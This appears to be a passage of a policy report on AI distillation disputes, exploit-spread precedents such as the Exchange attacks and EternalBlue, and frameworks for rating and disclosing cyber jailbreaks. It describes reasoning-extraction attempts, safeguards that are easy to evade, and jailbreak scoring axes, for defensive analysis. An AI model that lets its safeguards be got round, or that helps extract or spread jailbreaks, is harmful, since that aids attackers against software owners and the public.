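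OpenAI then strengthened its own protection. In internal tests it published on November 20, attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning from an earlier request succeeded 54% of the time on GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time on GPT-6.2 Astra, according to unwire.hk's *美國 AI 加強反蒸餾* (2026). For the request in progress, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. If attempts succeed independently, the average number a distiller needs for each success rose from about two to 500 in the first test and from about four to 111 in the second.

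A researcher at a large Chinese technology company gave a smaller estimate, telling the Chinese outlet 36Kr that useful data that once took one attempt to get might now take ten. A difference is to be expected because OpenAI measured access to hidden reasoning using attacks it chose, whereas a laboratory can also train on the ordinary answers that any customer receives.

### The replies

Among the accused companies, Moonshot has denied developing its models through distillation. DeepSeek didn't immediately respond to Reuters about OpenAI's memo, nor did Zhipu about Anthropic's October claims. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson who called the American agencies' allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers use everywhere, including in the United States.

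The companies making the accusations agree that distillation is a neutral technique, but they object to the false identities, broken terms of service and scale of the collection. The ministry's statement doesn't address the detailed claims about accounts. In private talks in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting where distillation amounted to theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitment, according to the Reuters review.

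It is unsettled whether copying a model through its answers amounts to theft, and LawAI criticises discussions that assume it does. The original developer still has its model after a rival copies some of the model's abilities. The clearest wrong is a breach of the contract that forbids customers to train competing models on the answers. Using stolen cards and keys is a crime whether or not the copying is theft.

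The ministry also says American companies distil Chinese models. The Frontier Model Forum would count this as authorised where the Chinese developer has published the model under a licence that permits it, so the two practices aren't necessarily equivalent. A stronger objection concerns the data used to train American models. Fortune (2026) framed the February dispute as a question of where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins, and standard practice includes training on books, articles and code whose authors never agreed to it. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. This weakens the developers' moral claim to their models' answers, but it doesn't affect whether distillation spreads dangerous abilities.

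### Does distillation explain the rivals' progress?

Anthropic argues that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on American models. The volumes in the February report make this hard to believe for DeepSeek. If an average exchange contained 2,000 tokens, an invented but plausible figure, DeepSeek would have collected 300 million tokens and MiniMax 26 billion. Initial training of a large model commonly uses more than ten trillion, so DeepSeek's tokens would be about 0.003% of the total.

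That comparison understates the effect, because laboratories use distilled answers mostly in later training, where a small amount of good data makes a large difference. In 2023, Stanford researchers used 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model to teach the leaked LLaMA to follow instructions, though following instructions is much easier than frontier-level programming. Anthropic says its research found significant gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories harvested, but it has published no figures with that claim.

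Interconnects' *GLM-5.3*, however, says the simplest explanation for that model's performance is that Zhipu is very good at its work. The company reported that it used the same base model as for GLM-5.2 and greatly extended the later training. Skill and distillation could both have contributed, since distilled answers would be used in later training, and Zhipu's description doesn't settle where its training data came from. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that the disclosures don't quantify how much distillation contributes to China's AI sector.

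The stronger defences offer a rough test of whether laboratories depended on distillation, because those that did should slow down once they lose access. One person in China's AI data business thought anti-distillation measures might affect Chinese models more than limits on chips do, according to unwire.hk. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests Chinese models' lag behind American ones could grow from between three and six months to nine months. But Washington tightened the chip restrictions during the same months, so if the gap widens, it will be hard to tell which measure caused it.

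### Do copies lose the safeguards?

Developers and officials often say that a copied model lacks the original's safeguards. The Forum writes that distilled models have learned "little, if any" of the original's safety training, but cites no test. According to ASIS International, a White House memo from April warns that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip security protocols. Anthropic wrote in February that copies were "unlikely" to keep the safeguards, and by September that the safeguards "do not transfer", but it gave no figures.

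Most safeguards don't carry over when a laboratory copies a model through its answers, because they run outside the model. Refusal training can partly carry over, because refusals are also answers, and a copy trained on a mixture that includes them would probably learn to refuse some requests. How much the copy refuses depends on which answers the laboratory keeps and on any safety training it adds.

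The closest thing to a measurement comes from tests of GLM-5.3. CAISSI, a US government testing centre, rated it the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations released so far, and Anthropic found the model's safeguards easy to evade in its own tests, CNN Chile reports. These results don't show that distillation weakened the safeguards, since Zhipu might have released the same safeguards with a model trained entirely on its own data. Showing that would require training two copies of one base model, only one of them on Claude's answers, and giving both the same harmful requests.

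More importantly for security, Anthropic says that in its research, a model distilled from a frontier model could help with dangerous biological or cyber work even when the collected answers contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning carries over. If that is correct, blocking dangerous questions wouldn't keep dangerous abilities out of a copy, and developers would also have to stop the bulk collection of harmless answers. No outside laboratory appears to have repeated the experiment. Inherited refusals matter less for open-weight copies, since users can easily remove them.

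## What happened when many attackers held the same software exploit

No public case yet involves many hostile groups using one powerful AI capability at once and causing widespread damage. The closest precedents come from ordinary software, where an exploit (a working method of attacking a software flaw) has several times spread from one group to many. They are also better documented than the misuse of AI models, because outside investigators could examine the victims' machines. The most useful precedent is the early 2021 attacks on Exchange, Microsoft's email server software.

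### From one group to more than ten

An attacker who combined four flaws in Exchange could take over any server reachable over the internet without knowing a password. The flaws affected the version that organisations ran on their own machines, not Microsoft's online service.

The security researcher Orange Tsai found the flaws in December 2020 and told Microsoft on January 5, 2021, according to the newsletter Risky Biz. Someone was already using them by then. The security company Volexity traced break-ins back to January 3, and US prosecutors allege that the attacks began in late 2020.

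When Microsoft released a patch on March 2, it described the attacks as "limited and targeted" and attributed them to one group, which it called Hafnium (Microsoft, 2021). But *Exchange servers under siege* (2021), by the Slovak security company ESET, lists the other groups ESET had seen using the flaws, five of them before the patch came out.

| First seen by ESET, 2021 | Group | Victims |
|---|---|---|
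| February 28 | Tick | An IT services company in East Asia |
| March 1 | LuckyMouse | A government body in the Middle East |
| March 1 | Calypso | Government bodies in the Middle East and South America |
| March 1 | Websiic (unidentified) | Companies in Asia and a government body in Eastern Europe |
| March 2, hours before the patch | Winnti Group | An oil company and a construction equipment company in East Asia |
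| March 3 | Tonto Team | Two companies in Eastern Europe |
| March 3 | Unidentified users of the ShadowPad malware | A software company in East Asia and a property company in the Middle East |
| March 3 | "Opera" (unidentified) | About 650 servers, mostly in the US and Europe |
| March 3 | Unidentified, installing server backdoors | Four servers in Asia and South America |
| March 4 | Mikroceen | A utility in Central Asia |
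| March 5 | DLTMiner | Servers that others had already attacked, used for mining cryptocurrency |

By March 10, ESET had found web shells, small programs that let an intruder control a server remotely, on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries. The true number was higher, because ESET could see only servers running its products.

The number of groups is less certain. ESET could not identify four of the eleven in the table, and some of those may have belonged to groups listed elsewhere in it. DLTMiner may have taken over other groups' web shells instead of using the exploit itself. But according to slides from a talk at Botconf (2022), a security conference, Hafnium was probably not among the groups ESET saw, which would add one.

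Even on a cautious count, several groups exploited the same flaws at the same time, before a patch existed. ESET doesn't know how they got the exploit, but they can't have worked it out from the patch. A common source seems more likely than five separate discoveries within three days, after two months in which only Hafnium was known to have the exploit.

### The race to attack before the repair

The "Opera" attacks began at 4:23 a.m. UTC on March 3, a few hours after Microsoft released the patch. A patch lets attackers who don't yet have an exploit find the flaw by comparing the old and new code, and it gives attackers who already have one a reason to hurry. From March 9, researchers and security companies published code demonstrating the attack, according to DomainTools, and more attackers joined in.

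Defenders patched quickly by the standards of software repair. Microsoft's *Protecting on-premises Exchange Servers against recent attacks* (2021) counts nearly 400,000 Exchange servers on March 1, just over 100,000 still vulnerable on March 9, and about 82,000 a few days later. The Record's *Microsoft* reports that about 30,000 were still vulnerable three weeks after the patch. If nearly all the servers were vulnerable at the start, the number of vulnerable servers halved about every three and a half days in the first week and about once a week after that.

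Late attackers could still break into servers whose owners had not patched them. A criminal group using ransomware called Pydomer made many of its break-ins between March 18 and 20, over two weeks after the patch, and still placed web shells on about 1,500 systems. Microsoft's *Analyzing attacks taking advantage of the Exchange Server vulnerabilities* (2021) reports that not all of those systems later received ransomware, and that the total number of ransomware attacks through Exchange was extremely small by March 25.

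The spread of the exploit multiplied the break-ins, but it didn't cause the wave of ransomware that many people feared. It also didn't account for every victim, since a single group can do a great deal of damage. FBI official Brett Leatherman said in 2026 that Hafnium's campaign had compromised more than 12,700 US organisations. The other groups clearly widened the range of targets. Mikroceen attacked a utility in Central Asia, the region it usually targets, while DLTMiner sought any server with computing power to steal.

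### Several intruders in one server

ESET's *Number of APT groups exploiting the latest Exchange vulnerabilities grows* says that several groups sometimes targeted the same organisation. Microsoft found more than one web shell on many of the unpatched servers it examined.

Some intruders then competed for control of the same servers. The operators of Lemon Duck, a network of hijacked computers used for mining cryptocurrency, broke into a server that already contained another attacker's files. They removed those files and closed one of the flaws so that nobody else could get in the same way. An owner who then checked the server could have wrongly concluded that it was safe.

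Overlapping break-ins made the clean-up harder. Microsoft warned in *Multiple Security Updates Released for Exchange Server* (2021) that applying the patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. Each owner had to patch the server, look for every intruder and replace any stolen passwords. Some had very little time, because attackers using DoejoCrypt, another kind of ransomware, sometimes launched it less than half an hour after stealing passwords.

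By the end of March, hundreds of US servers still contained web shells that their owners hadn't removed. In April 2021 the FBI, with a court's permission, remotely deleted only those left by one early group, according to the Justice Department. The FBI didn't patch the servers or look for anything else, so other intruders could still have had access.

A shared exploit is also weak evidence of who carried out an attack. Investigators must rely on other traces, and groups share those too. ShadowPad was exclusive to the Winnti Group until the end of 2019, but by 2021 ESET knew of at least five more groups using it. Hafnium was easier to recognise because nobody else was using its particular web shells at the time, prosecutors allege.

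Even so, the US and its allies took until July 2021 to blame China's Ministry of State Security for the campaign. A suspect, Xu Zewei, first appeared in a US court in April 2026 (Justice Department, *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*). The charges against him are unproven. His co-defendant is still at large, and the US is offering up to $10 million for information on his whereabouts (Cluley, 2026, *$10 million bounty offered for Chinese Hafnium hacker*). Much of the delay has to do with borders and extradition, so the number of attackers explains only part of it.

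### EternalBlue

The damage was much greater in 2017, after an exploit called EternalBlue leaked. The US National Security Agency had developed it to break into Windows computers. Microsoft patched the flaw it used on March 14, and a month later an unidentified group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit for anyone to use.

On May 12, 59 days after the patch, ransomware called WannaCry began spreading using EternalBlue. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and the UK's National Audit Office found that it disrupted at least 81 of England's 236 health service trusts. NotPetya followed on June 27 and destroyed data at companies around the world. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at about $10 billion. The US and UK governments attribute WannaCry to North Korea and NotPetya to the Russian military.

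The harm an exploit causes depends heavily on who obtains it. Two states caused far more disruption with EternalBlue than the many attackers who exploited Exchange are known to have caused by late March 2021. One reason is that WannaCry and NotPetya copied themselves from machine to machine without anyone directing them. EternalBlue wasn't solely responsible for NotPetya's damage, because NotPetya also spread with stolen passwords, which let it move from one unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network.

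### How the risk grows with the number of holders

Several groups holding the same exploit can pose a large combined risk even if each seems unlikely to cause serious harm. If each of *n* groups independently causes such harm with probability *p*, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, the same formula as for leaks from a group of approved users. If *p* is 5%, the chance is about 40% with ten groups and about 64% with twenty.

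Real groups react to the same events, so their choices aren't independent. Suppose instead that there is a 10% chance of an event such as a patch announcement. If it happens, each group has a 50% chance of attacking, and otherwise nobody attacks. Each group's overall chance of attacking is still 5%.

| How ten holders behave | At least one harmful event | Five or more |
|---|---|---|
| They choose independently | 40% | About 1 in 16,000 |
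| They react to a common event | 10% | 6% |
| They all make the same choice | 5% | 5% |

Correlation makes a quiet year more likely, but it also makes many simultaneous attacks much more likely. That may be worse for defenders, because the few specialists in a country who handle break-ins can't help every victim in the same week. The Exchange attacks of early March were closer to this pattern of many attacks at once.

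Defenders also adapt, but if they learn only from the first attack, the chance of at least one harmful event stays at 40%. They can at best prevent the later attacks, which lowers the expected number of harmful events from 0.5 to 0.4. If a warning before anyone attacks halves *p* to 2.5%, the chance of at least one event falls to about 22%. But a warning could also set off a race, and if that doubled *p* to 10%, the chance would rise to about 65%.

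### When nobody means any harm

The calculation above concerns groups that might attack, but a related problem arises among people with good intentions. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described it in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several people can each take some action alone, and each will do so if they judge that it would do more good than harm. Since one person is enough, the most optimistic person determines whether it happens, and the most optimistic estimate is often wrong.

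"The Unilateralist's Curse" describes a group of scientists who have accidentally created a dangerous form of HIV and must decide whether to publish. Security researchers who could release code for the Exchange attack faced a similar choice. Publishing the code helps defenders test their servers, but it also helps attackers, and nobody can take it back.

Suppose the true value of publishing is −1, and each researcher estimates it with a random error that has a standard deviation of 1. Each researcher then has a 16% chance of wrongly judging that publishing would be good. If five researchers decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

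Bostrom and his colleagues propose that people in this position be less willing to act alone, for instance by discussing the decision or deferring to the group. If the five researchers published only when at least three agreed, the chance of a mistaken publication would fall to about 3%. This works only for people who care about the group's judgement, so it could restrain a developer deciding whether to publish a model's weights, or a hobbyist with a new jailbreak, but not a ransomware gang.

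### How a model differs from an exploit

A model that can find flaws and write exploits is more dangerous in one respect than the exploit in the Exchange case. A patch makes an exploit useless on every machine that receives it, but the model may produce another the next day.

The defenders' work could grow as well. About 7.5% of Exchange servers were still vulnerable after three weeks, despite an unusual effort by Microsoft that included a one-click repair tool and updates for versions it no longer supported. Suppose an organisation's software has ten serious flaws and the organisation has a 7.5% chance of missing each repair. The chance that it misses at least one is

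1 − 0.925<sup>10</sup> ≈ 54%.

As with the attackers, the formula assumes independence. In practice, careful organisations repair nearly everything, while neglectful ones miss many repairs. Fewer organisations would therefore be exposed than the formula implies, but each of them would have many unrepaired vulnerabilities.

Other differences make a model less dangerous than an exploit. The Exchange exploit worked immediately on hundreds of thousands of known targets, while someone with access to a model has to pay for computing power, search for a flaw and check that the result works. The developer of a hosted model can also cut off a user's access, whereas nobody could take the Exchange exploit away from the groups that had it. The comparison is closest for a weight leak, because the developer can't cut off people who have their own copy of the model.

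### Do different users find the same flaws?

If every model finds the same flaws, ten attackers with a model aren't much more dangerous than one, and a defender with the same model can find and fix those flaws first. But if each search finds different flaws, each additional attacker increases the danger, and defenders can't predict what the attackers will find.

If ten attackers each find a random tenth of a program's flaws, together they find about 65% of them. Defenders would have to fix about 85% of all the flaws to leave the ten attackers, combined, with no more than one attacker would have had if nothing were fixed.

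Two estimates from 2017 suggest that human researchers seldom found the same software flaws. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation studied more than 200 exploits from a private collection and estimated that outsiders would discover and disclose about 5.7% of the underlying flaws within a year. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris examined more than 4,300 flaws and put the yearly rediscovery rate at 15% to 20%. They looked mainly at browsers and other heavily examined software, where duplicate discoveries are more likely. RAND's figure is probably too low because it excludes discoveries that other people kept secret.

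If Hafnium found the Exchange flaws separately from Tsai, the flaws belong to the minority that more than one party discovers independently. But ESET acknowledges that the attackers might have obtained the information some other way.

AI could raise these rates, since many people now search for flaws with the same few models. When Anthropic checked the flaws in Amazon's report in June 2026, its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 all identified the ones that Fable 5 had found. But these flaws were an easy sample, because they were either already public or planted by Amazon's researchers. The check therefore doesn't show how often two models would find the same obscure flaw.

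A better test would give two models the same large program. If one finds *n*<sub>1</sub> flaws, the other finds *n*<sub>2</sub>, and *m* appear on both lists, the total number of flaws is roughly

*N* ≈ *n*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub>/*m*.

If two models each find 100 flaws in a program and 20 of those are the same, the program has about 500 flaws, and most are still undiscovered. If 80 are the same, it has about 125, and defenders who fix every flaw on either list have nearly finished. Easy flaws are more likely than hard ones to appear on both lists, so the true total would be higher than these estimates, and the remaining flaws would be the hard ones that only the best models can find.

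### How quickly attackers use a flaw

Attackers had become much faster at exploiting software flaws before the current models existed. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that the average time between a patch and exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. The security company VulnCheck found that about 32% of the flaws newly known to be under attack in the first half of 2025 showed signs of exploitation on or before the day they were disclosed.

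These figures cover only flaws that somebody exploited, and attackers never use most flaws. They also predate Claude Mythos Preview and its successors, so they can't show how much those models have changed the pace. Schappert (2026), in *Mythos access by Discord group reveals real danger of AI-powered hacking*, claims that Mythos has cut the time available for patching from days to a few hours. She gives no measurements and dates the model's debut to February instead of April.

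Even on the older figures, about 37% of machines are still unpatched when the attacks begin. This assumes that attackers need five days and that the number of unpatched machines halves every three and a half days, as it did in the first week after the Exchange patch. The proportion would probably be higher for a less famous flaw, without a campaign like Microsoft's to promote the patch.

### The argument for wide access

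Many of the additional holders would be defenders, although the discussion so far has treated each one as an additional danger. In *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a US House subcommittee, Meserole (2026) argues that AI systems can act as "friendly attackers" that find weaknesses before criminals do. They can also write and test repairs and sort through security alerts, which would help organisations with few specialists. Meserole directs the Frontier Model Forum, so his optimism about its members' products calls for some caution, but Mozilla has used Mythos Preview to repair Firefox.

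Restricting a model to one party is also dangerous. The NSA kept EternalBlue secret, so Microsoft didn't know about the flaw and couldn't fix it for anyone. Hafnium apparently had the Exchange exploit to itself for about two months, before any patch existed to protect its victims. If only one government or company had a much stronger model, it could break into its rivals' systems with little fear of retaliation in kind. Its rivals might also feel pressure to steal the model or attack first. Wider access reduces this advantage and gives more people the means to discover what the strongest party is doing.

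Meserole favours giving defenders advanced capabilities first, through programmes such as Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber. This is a reasonable compromise if other developers take months to catch up and defenders use that time to fix vulnerabilities. It helps less when organisations are slow to install patches. Microsoft's Exchange patch was free and heavily promoted, but about 30,000 servers were still unprotected three weeks later.

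Microsoft says that small and medium-sized businesses most often ran this type of server. Meserole expects small, poorly funded operators in sectors such as water and healthcare to become more attractive targets, because automation lets attackers go after victims that previously weren't worth the effort. Access to a model that is better at finding flaws would not help those operators much unless someone also installed the patches for them.

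## Rating, reporting and fixing jailbreaks

A developer has to hear about a jailbreak and decide how urgent it is before fixing it. During the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic and the US government had no agreed way to judge how urgent a jailbreak was. In July 2026 Anthropic proposed one in a draft it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners.

### Anthropic's severity scale

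The five levels of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below. With a hypothetical factor of five, a critical jailbreak would be 125 times as serious as a low one.

An assessor scores each jailbreak on four axes, including capability gain and breadth. The top score for capability gain, 4, requires expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score drops if many of the model's answers are wrong and the attacker needs expertise to pick out the good ones. Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack that the technique works for. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores zero for breadth.

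Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. Discoverability is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score for discoverability, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets zero.

Capability gain and ease of weaponization involve different skills. A jailbreak that produces exploits impressive to professional hackers, but works only for someone unusually good at prompting AI models, would score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponization.

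The assessor adds the four scores to get a provisional level. Adding suits a scale whose levels grow exponentially, because

log(*ab*) = log *a* + log *b*,

so adding scores that behave like logarithms amounts to multiplying the quantities they stand for. But a sum works badly for a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing new, since high scores on the other axes could still produce a high total. Anthropic therefore ends the scoring when capability gain is zero and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

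The final level can be higher than the provisional one but never lower. Anthropic's reasons for raising it include a single output dangerous enough to need a response by itself, a weakness the developer can't fix soon, and a jailbreak that becomes worse when combined with another unfixed one. Not allowing the level to be lowered makes it harder for a developer to play down an embarrassing result, although the developer can still choose low scores initially.

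Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw. Jailbreaking a model into finding it would have given a large capability gain in December 2021 but would give none today. A technique that found only Log4Shell in 2021 would score zero for breadth. The assessor could still raise the final level, because Anthropic lists a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software as an example of a dangerous output.

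In the present-day case, the zero for capability gain makes the same behaviour CJS-0, and the assessor never reaches the other axes.

Ratings can therefore go out of date quickly. If open-weight models catch up within four to eight months, as AISI estimated, many high ratings would fall to zero within a year even if no one fixed the jailbreaks. A developer shouldn't count that as a success, because it means the dangerous ability has spread.

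Amazon's method for Fable 5 would be hard to rate, because Anthropic doesn't specify how thoroughly an assessor must look for rarer abilities before scoring capability gain as zero. The two sides in June could have used this scale and still disagreed.

### What the Frontier Model Forum changed

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum published version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware calls Anthropic's document "strikingly similar" but couldn't confirm that Anthropic helped write the Forum's.

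The Forum uses the same four axes under slightly different names and scores each from zero to three. Capability gain and scope make up a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. Severity and likelihood together determine a final rating from low to critical.

Capability gain also sets a lower and an upper limit on the rest of the rating. These limits can separate jailbreaks that would get the same total if their scores were simply added. Suppose a secret jailbreak scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for scope and zero on the other two axes, while a well-known trick scores 1 for capability gain, zero for scope and 2 on each of the others. Both add up to 5, though the secret jailbreak is much more dangerous in the hands of a skilled attacker.

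The top scores also differ from Anthropic's. A jailbreak gets 3 for capability gain if the model becomes about as good at cyberattacks as it would be without safeguards. It gets 3 for scope if the same technique works without redesign in at least two unrelated categories, such as finding software flaws and writing malware.

Developers must still deal with jailbreaks that score zero, which the Forum leaves to the platform's ordinary policies and standard cybersecurity ratings. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic, for example, could score zero if black-market services already sell such attacks, because it would give an attacker little.

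That is the only response Tom's Hardware reports for any score. Business Standard describes the scores as a way to decide which weaknesses to fix first but mentions no deadlines, and Anthropic's explanation of its own levels sets none. A "critical" rating would give a jailbreak top priority, but it wouldn't determine whether the developer must fix it within a day, warn the government or withdraw the model. Anthropic and the White House disagreed about withdrawal.

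The Forum's six members in June were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Meserole. Membership doesn't yet commit them to these ratings, because the Forum is collecting comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 was the cheapest model to jailbreak in FAR.AI's tests, wasn't a member, and neither were the Chinese laboratories. Both frameworks cover only cyber jailbreaks, so developers still have no equivalent shared scale for biological ones.

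### How many parties already have the jailbreak

Discoverability measures how easily new attackers can obtain a jailbreak, not how many already have it. The two usually rise together, because a public jailbreak has many potential users. But suppose three intelligence services each spend months developing the same jailbreak. An assessor who knows only how hard it was to find would give it a discoverability score near zero, even though three parties could use it at once.

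If the developer noticed all three in its logs, it could raise the final level under Anthropic's rule. But the reasons Anthropic lists don't include the number of users, so the assessor would have to think of it.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier proposal that comes closer to counting users. Its *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026) recommends that the US government rate each jailbreak's "diffusion", meaning how many people can obtain or reproduce it. The scale runs from a single sophisticated team, through less capable groups that share methods, to anyone who can copy a prompt.

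CNAS also rates jailbreaks by whether they work for a single answer, a conversation or a long autonomous task. Extending a jailbreak from one to another can take substantial work. Citing Anthropic's model card, CNAS reports that AISI jailbroke Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours but took days to extend the method to long tasks.

Nobody can count secret users directly, but duplicate reports give a clue. If each person who finds a jailbreak reports it with probability *q*, and *d* people report it independently, the number of finders is roughly

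*N* ≈ *d*/*q*.

If 10% of those who find a jailbreak report it, three reports suggest that about 30 have found it. The 10% is a guess, and criminals rarely report anything, but several independent reports of the same method are good reason to assume that hostile groups may have it too.

Neither framework scores the number of companies affected. Breadth and scope count tasks and targets, so a jailbreak that works on five companies' models can get the same score as one that works on a single model. The moving baseline could even lower the shared jailbreak's rating. If Google counts a jailbroken OpenAI model among the tools attackers already have, and OpenAI does the same with a jailbroken Google model, both could conclude that the jailbreak adds no capability. Assessors could avoid this by comparing only with tools that work without the jailbreak under review.

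| Proposal | What it rates about spread | Does it score the number of parties already using the jailbreak? | Does it score the number of companies' models affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's draft, July 2026 | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | No | No |
| Frontier Model Forum, version 1.0, November 2026 | How much money, access or equipment an attacker needs to find it | No | No |
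| CNAS, June 2026 | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Not directly | No, but the government would test each jailbreak on many models |

Another framework, 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, does make the number of models part of the score. Its "blast radius" increases with both the number of models a technique works on and the number of companies that make them. Blast radius is informative only alongside capability gain, because a jailbreak that works on ten weak chatbots may matter less than one that works on a single frontier model.

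### What happened with software scores

Developers can't expect to eliminate jailbreaks, so they need a way to choose which to fix first. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a June 2026 proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every possible jailbreak. Better safeguards are still worthwhile because they could make jailbreaks harder to find, which the proof doesn't address.

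Security teams have faced the same problem for about two decades with ordinary software flaws, which they rate from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). Anthropic modelled its proposal on CVSS. Resilient Cyber, a newsletter for security professionals, says a common scale is useful but warns against letting the score alone decide what to fix. A CVSS base score measures how bad a flaw could be in theory, but not whether anyone is exploiting it or whether attackers can reach the affected machine. The newsletter cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

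A newer system, EPSS, estimates the probability that attackers will use a flaw within the next 30 days. Resilient Cyber says it can reduce risk as much as a CVSS-based policy with an eighth of the repair work. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced its CVSS-based repair rules with a decision process that gives more weight to circumstances.

Neither jailbreak framework scores evidence of actual attacks separately. AI developers are in some ways better placed to collect this evidence than software companies, because requests to a hosted model pass through their own systems. Once a developer knows how a jailbreak works, it can search its records for other people who used it. The search would miss disguised versions of the jailbreak and any use on copies of the model running elsewhere, but finding even two unrelated attackers would show that simultaneous exploitation had begun.

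Resilient Cyber also wants ratings to reflect what the jailbroken model can access. The same technique is more dangerous against a model with access to a company's production systems than against a customer-service chatbot. Business Standard reports that Microsoft likewise judges an incident by its consequences rather than by the technique alone. The model's existing access matters most when an outsider manipulates somebody else's AI system, because a criminal using a personal account can choose which tools to connect.

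The newsletter also criticises the scales because the companies being rated wrote them. It suggests moving the work to an industry body such as OWASP, a software security organisation that is developing a broader scoring system called AIVSS. Its author is a founding member of the AIVSS project, so the suggestion isn't neutral, but the developers do have a conflict of interest.

### Where someone can report a jailbreak

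Before anyone can rate a jailbreak, its finder has to get a report to the right people. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Rich Barton-Cooper and Adam Gleave (2026) describe how difficult this can be. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, have both reported jailbreaks, so they know the process but also have a stake in changing it.

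They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. Each runs a bounty programme that pays for accepted reports of biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear findings. Participants have to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) and can't see the criteria the company uses to grade their work.

| Route, as of August 2026 | Who can use it | What the finder may publish | May the finder tell other developers? |
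|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, biological and related weapons | Accepted participants who sign an NDA | Nothing without Anthropic's consent, even after a repair | Unclear |
| OpenAI, biological and related weapons | Accepted participants who sign an NDA | The NDA covers all prompts, answers and findings | Unclear |
| Anthropic, cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 | Anyone; no NDA and no payment | Findings, once the finder and Anthropic have coordinated the timing | Yes |
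| Google DeepMind | Anyone, through a feedback button or a legal complaint form | No special agreement | No special agreement |
| SpaceXAI | Anyone, by email | No special agreement | No special agreement |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute Anthropic's more open cyber programme to outside pressure after the government restricted Fable 5. The timing fits, but there is also a practical reason to be more open about cyber than biology. If a jailbroken model reveals a software flaw, publishing a warning can help the software's owners fix it, whereas nobody can fix the human body's vulnerability to a biological weapon after seeing instructions for one. This justifies keeping the prompts and answers from biological jailbreaks secret, but it is a weaker reason for hiding that a jailbreak existed once the developer has fixed it.

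The other reporting routes were worse. Google's feedback button lets users complain about an answer but not explain the method that produced it. Google has argued that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, so a disclosure programme isn't the right solution. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, noting that some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples.

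In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that produced detailed help with a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. The company may have fixed the weakness, but he had no way of knowing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may discourage replies, because a record of the warning could help someone prove negligence. They have no direct evidence that this happened at SpaceXAI.

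Strict NDAs may also put off skilled testers. When OpenAI announced a biology bounty for GPT-5.5, users of the forum Hacker News complained that participants would have to stay silent and couldn't challenge a rejected report. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, people who find jailbreaks may sell them on the black market, but its own cyber programme for Fable 5 pays nothing.

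### Publishing or keeping quiet

Publishing a jailbreak pressures the developer to fix it and lets outsiders check the fix, but it also gives the method to people who couldn't have found it themselves. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking, so some of the people looking for these methods are dangerous.

If *h* attackers can use a jailbreak and the developer takes *R* days to fix it, a rough measure of the danger is

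*exposure* = *h* × *R*.

Suppose five attackers already have a method. If the developer takes 30 days to act on a private report, the exposure is 150 attacker-days. If publication brings a repair in one day but gives the method to 1,000 attackers, the exposure is 1,000 attacker-days, so a private report is better.

The answer changes if the developer ignores the report. With only five attackers, exposure reaches 1,000 attacker-days after 200 days and keeps growing. When Barton-Cooper described his case in August 2026, he had waited more than 200 days for a proper reply from SpaceXAI. But the formula counts every day of access equally, and with biological weapons a single day of wide access could do permanent harm. So when a developer ignores a report, the case for telling a government or another trusted body is stronger than the case for posting the jailbreak online.

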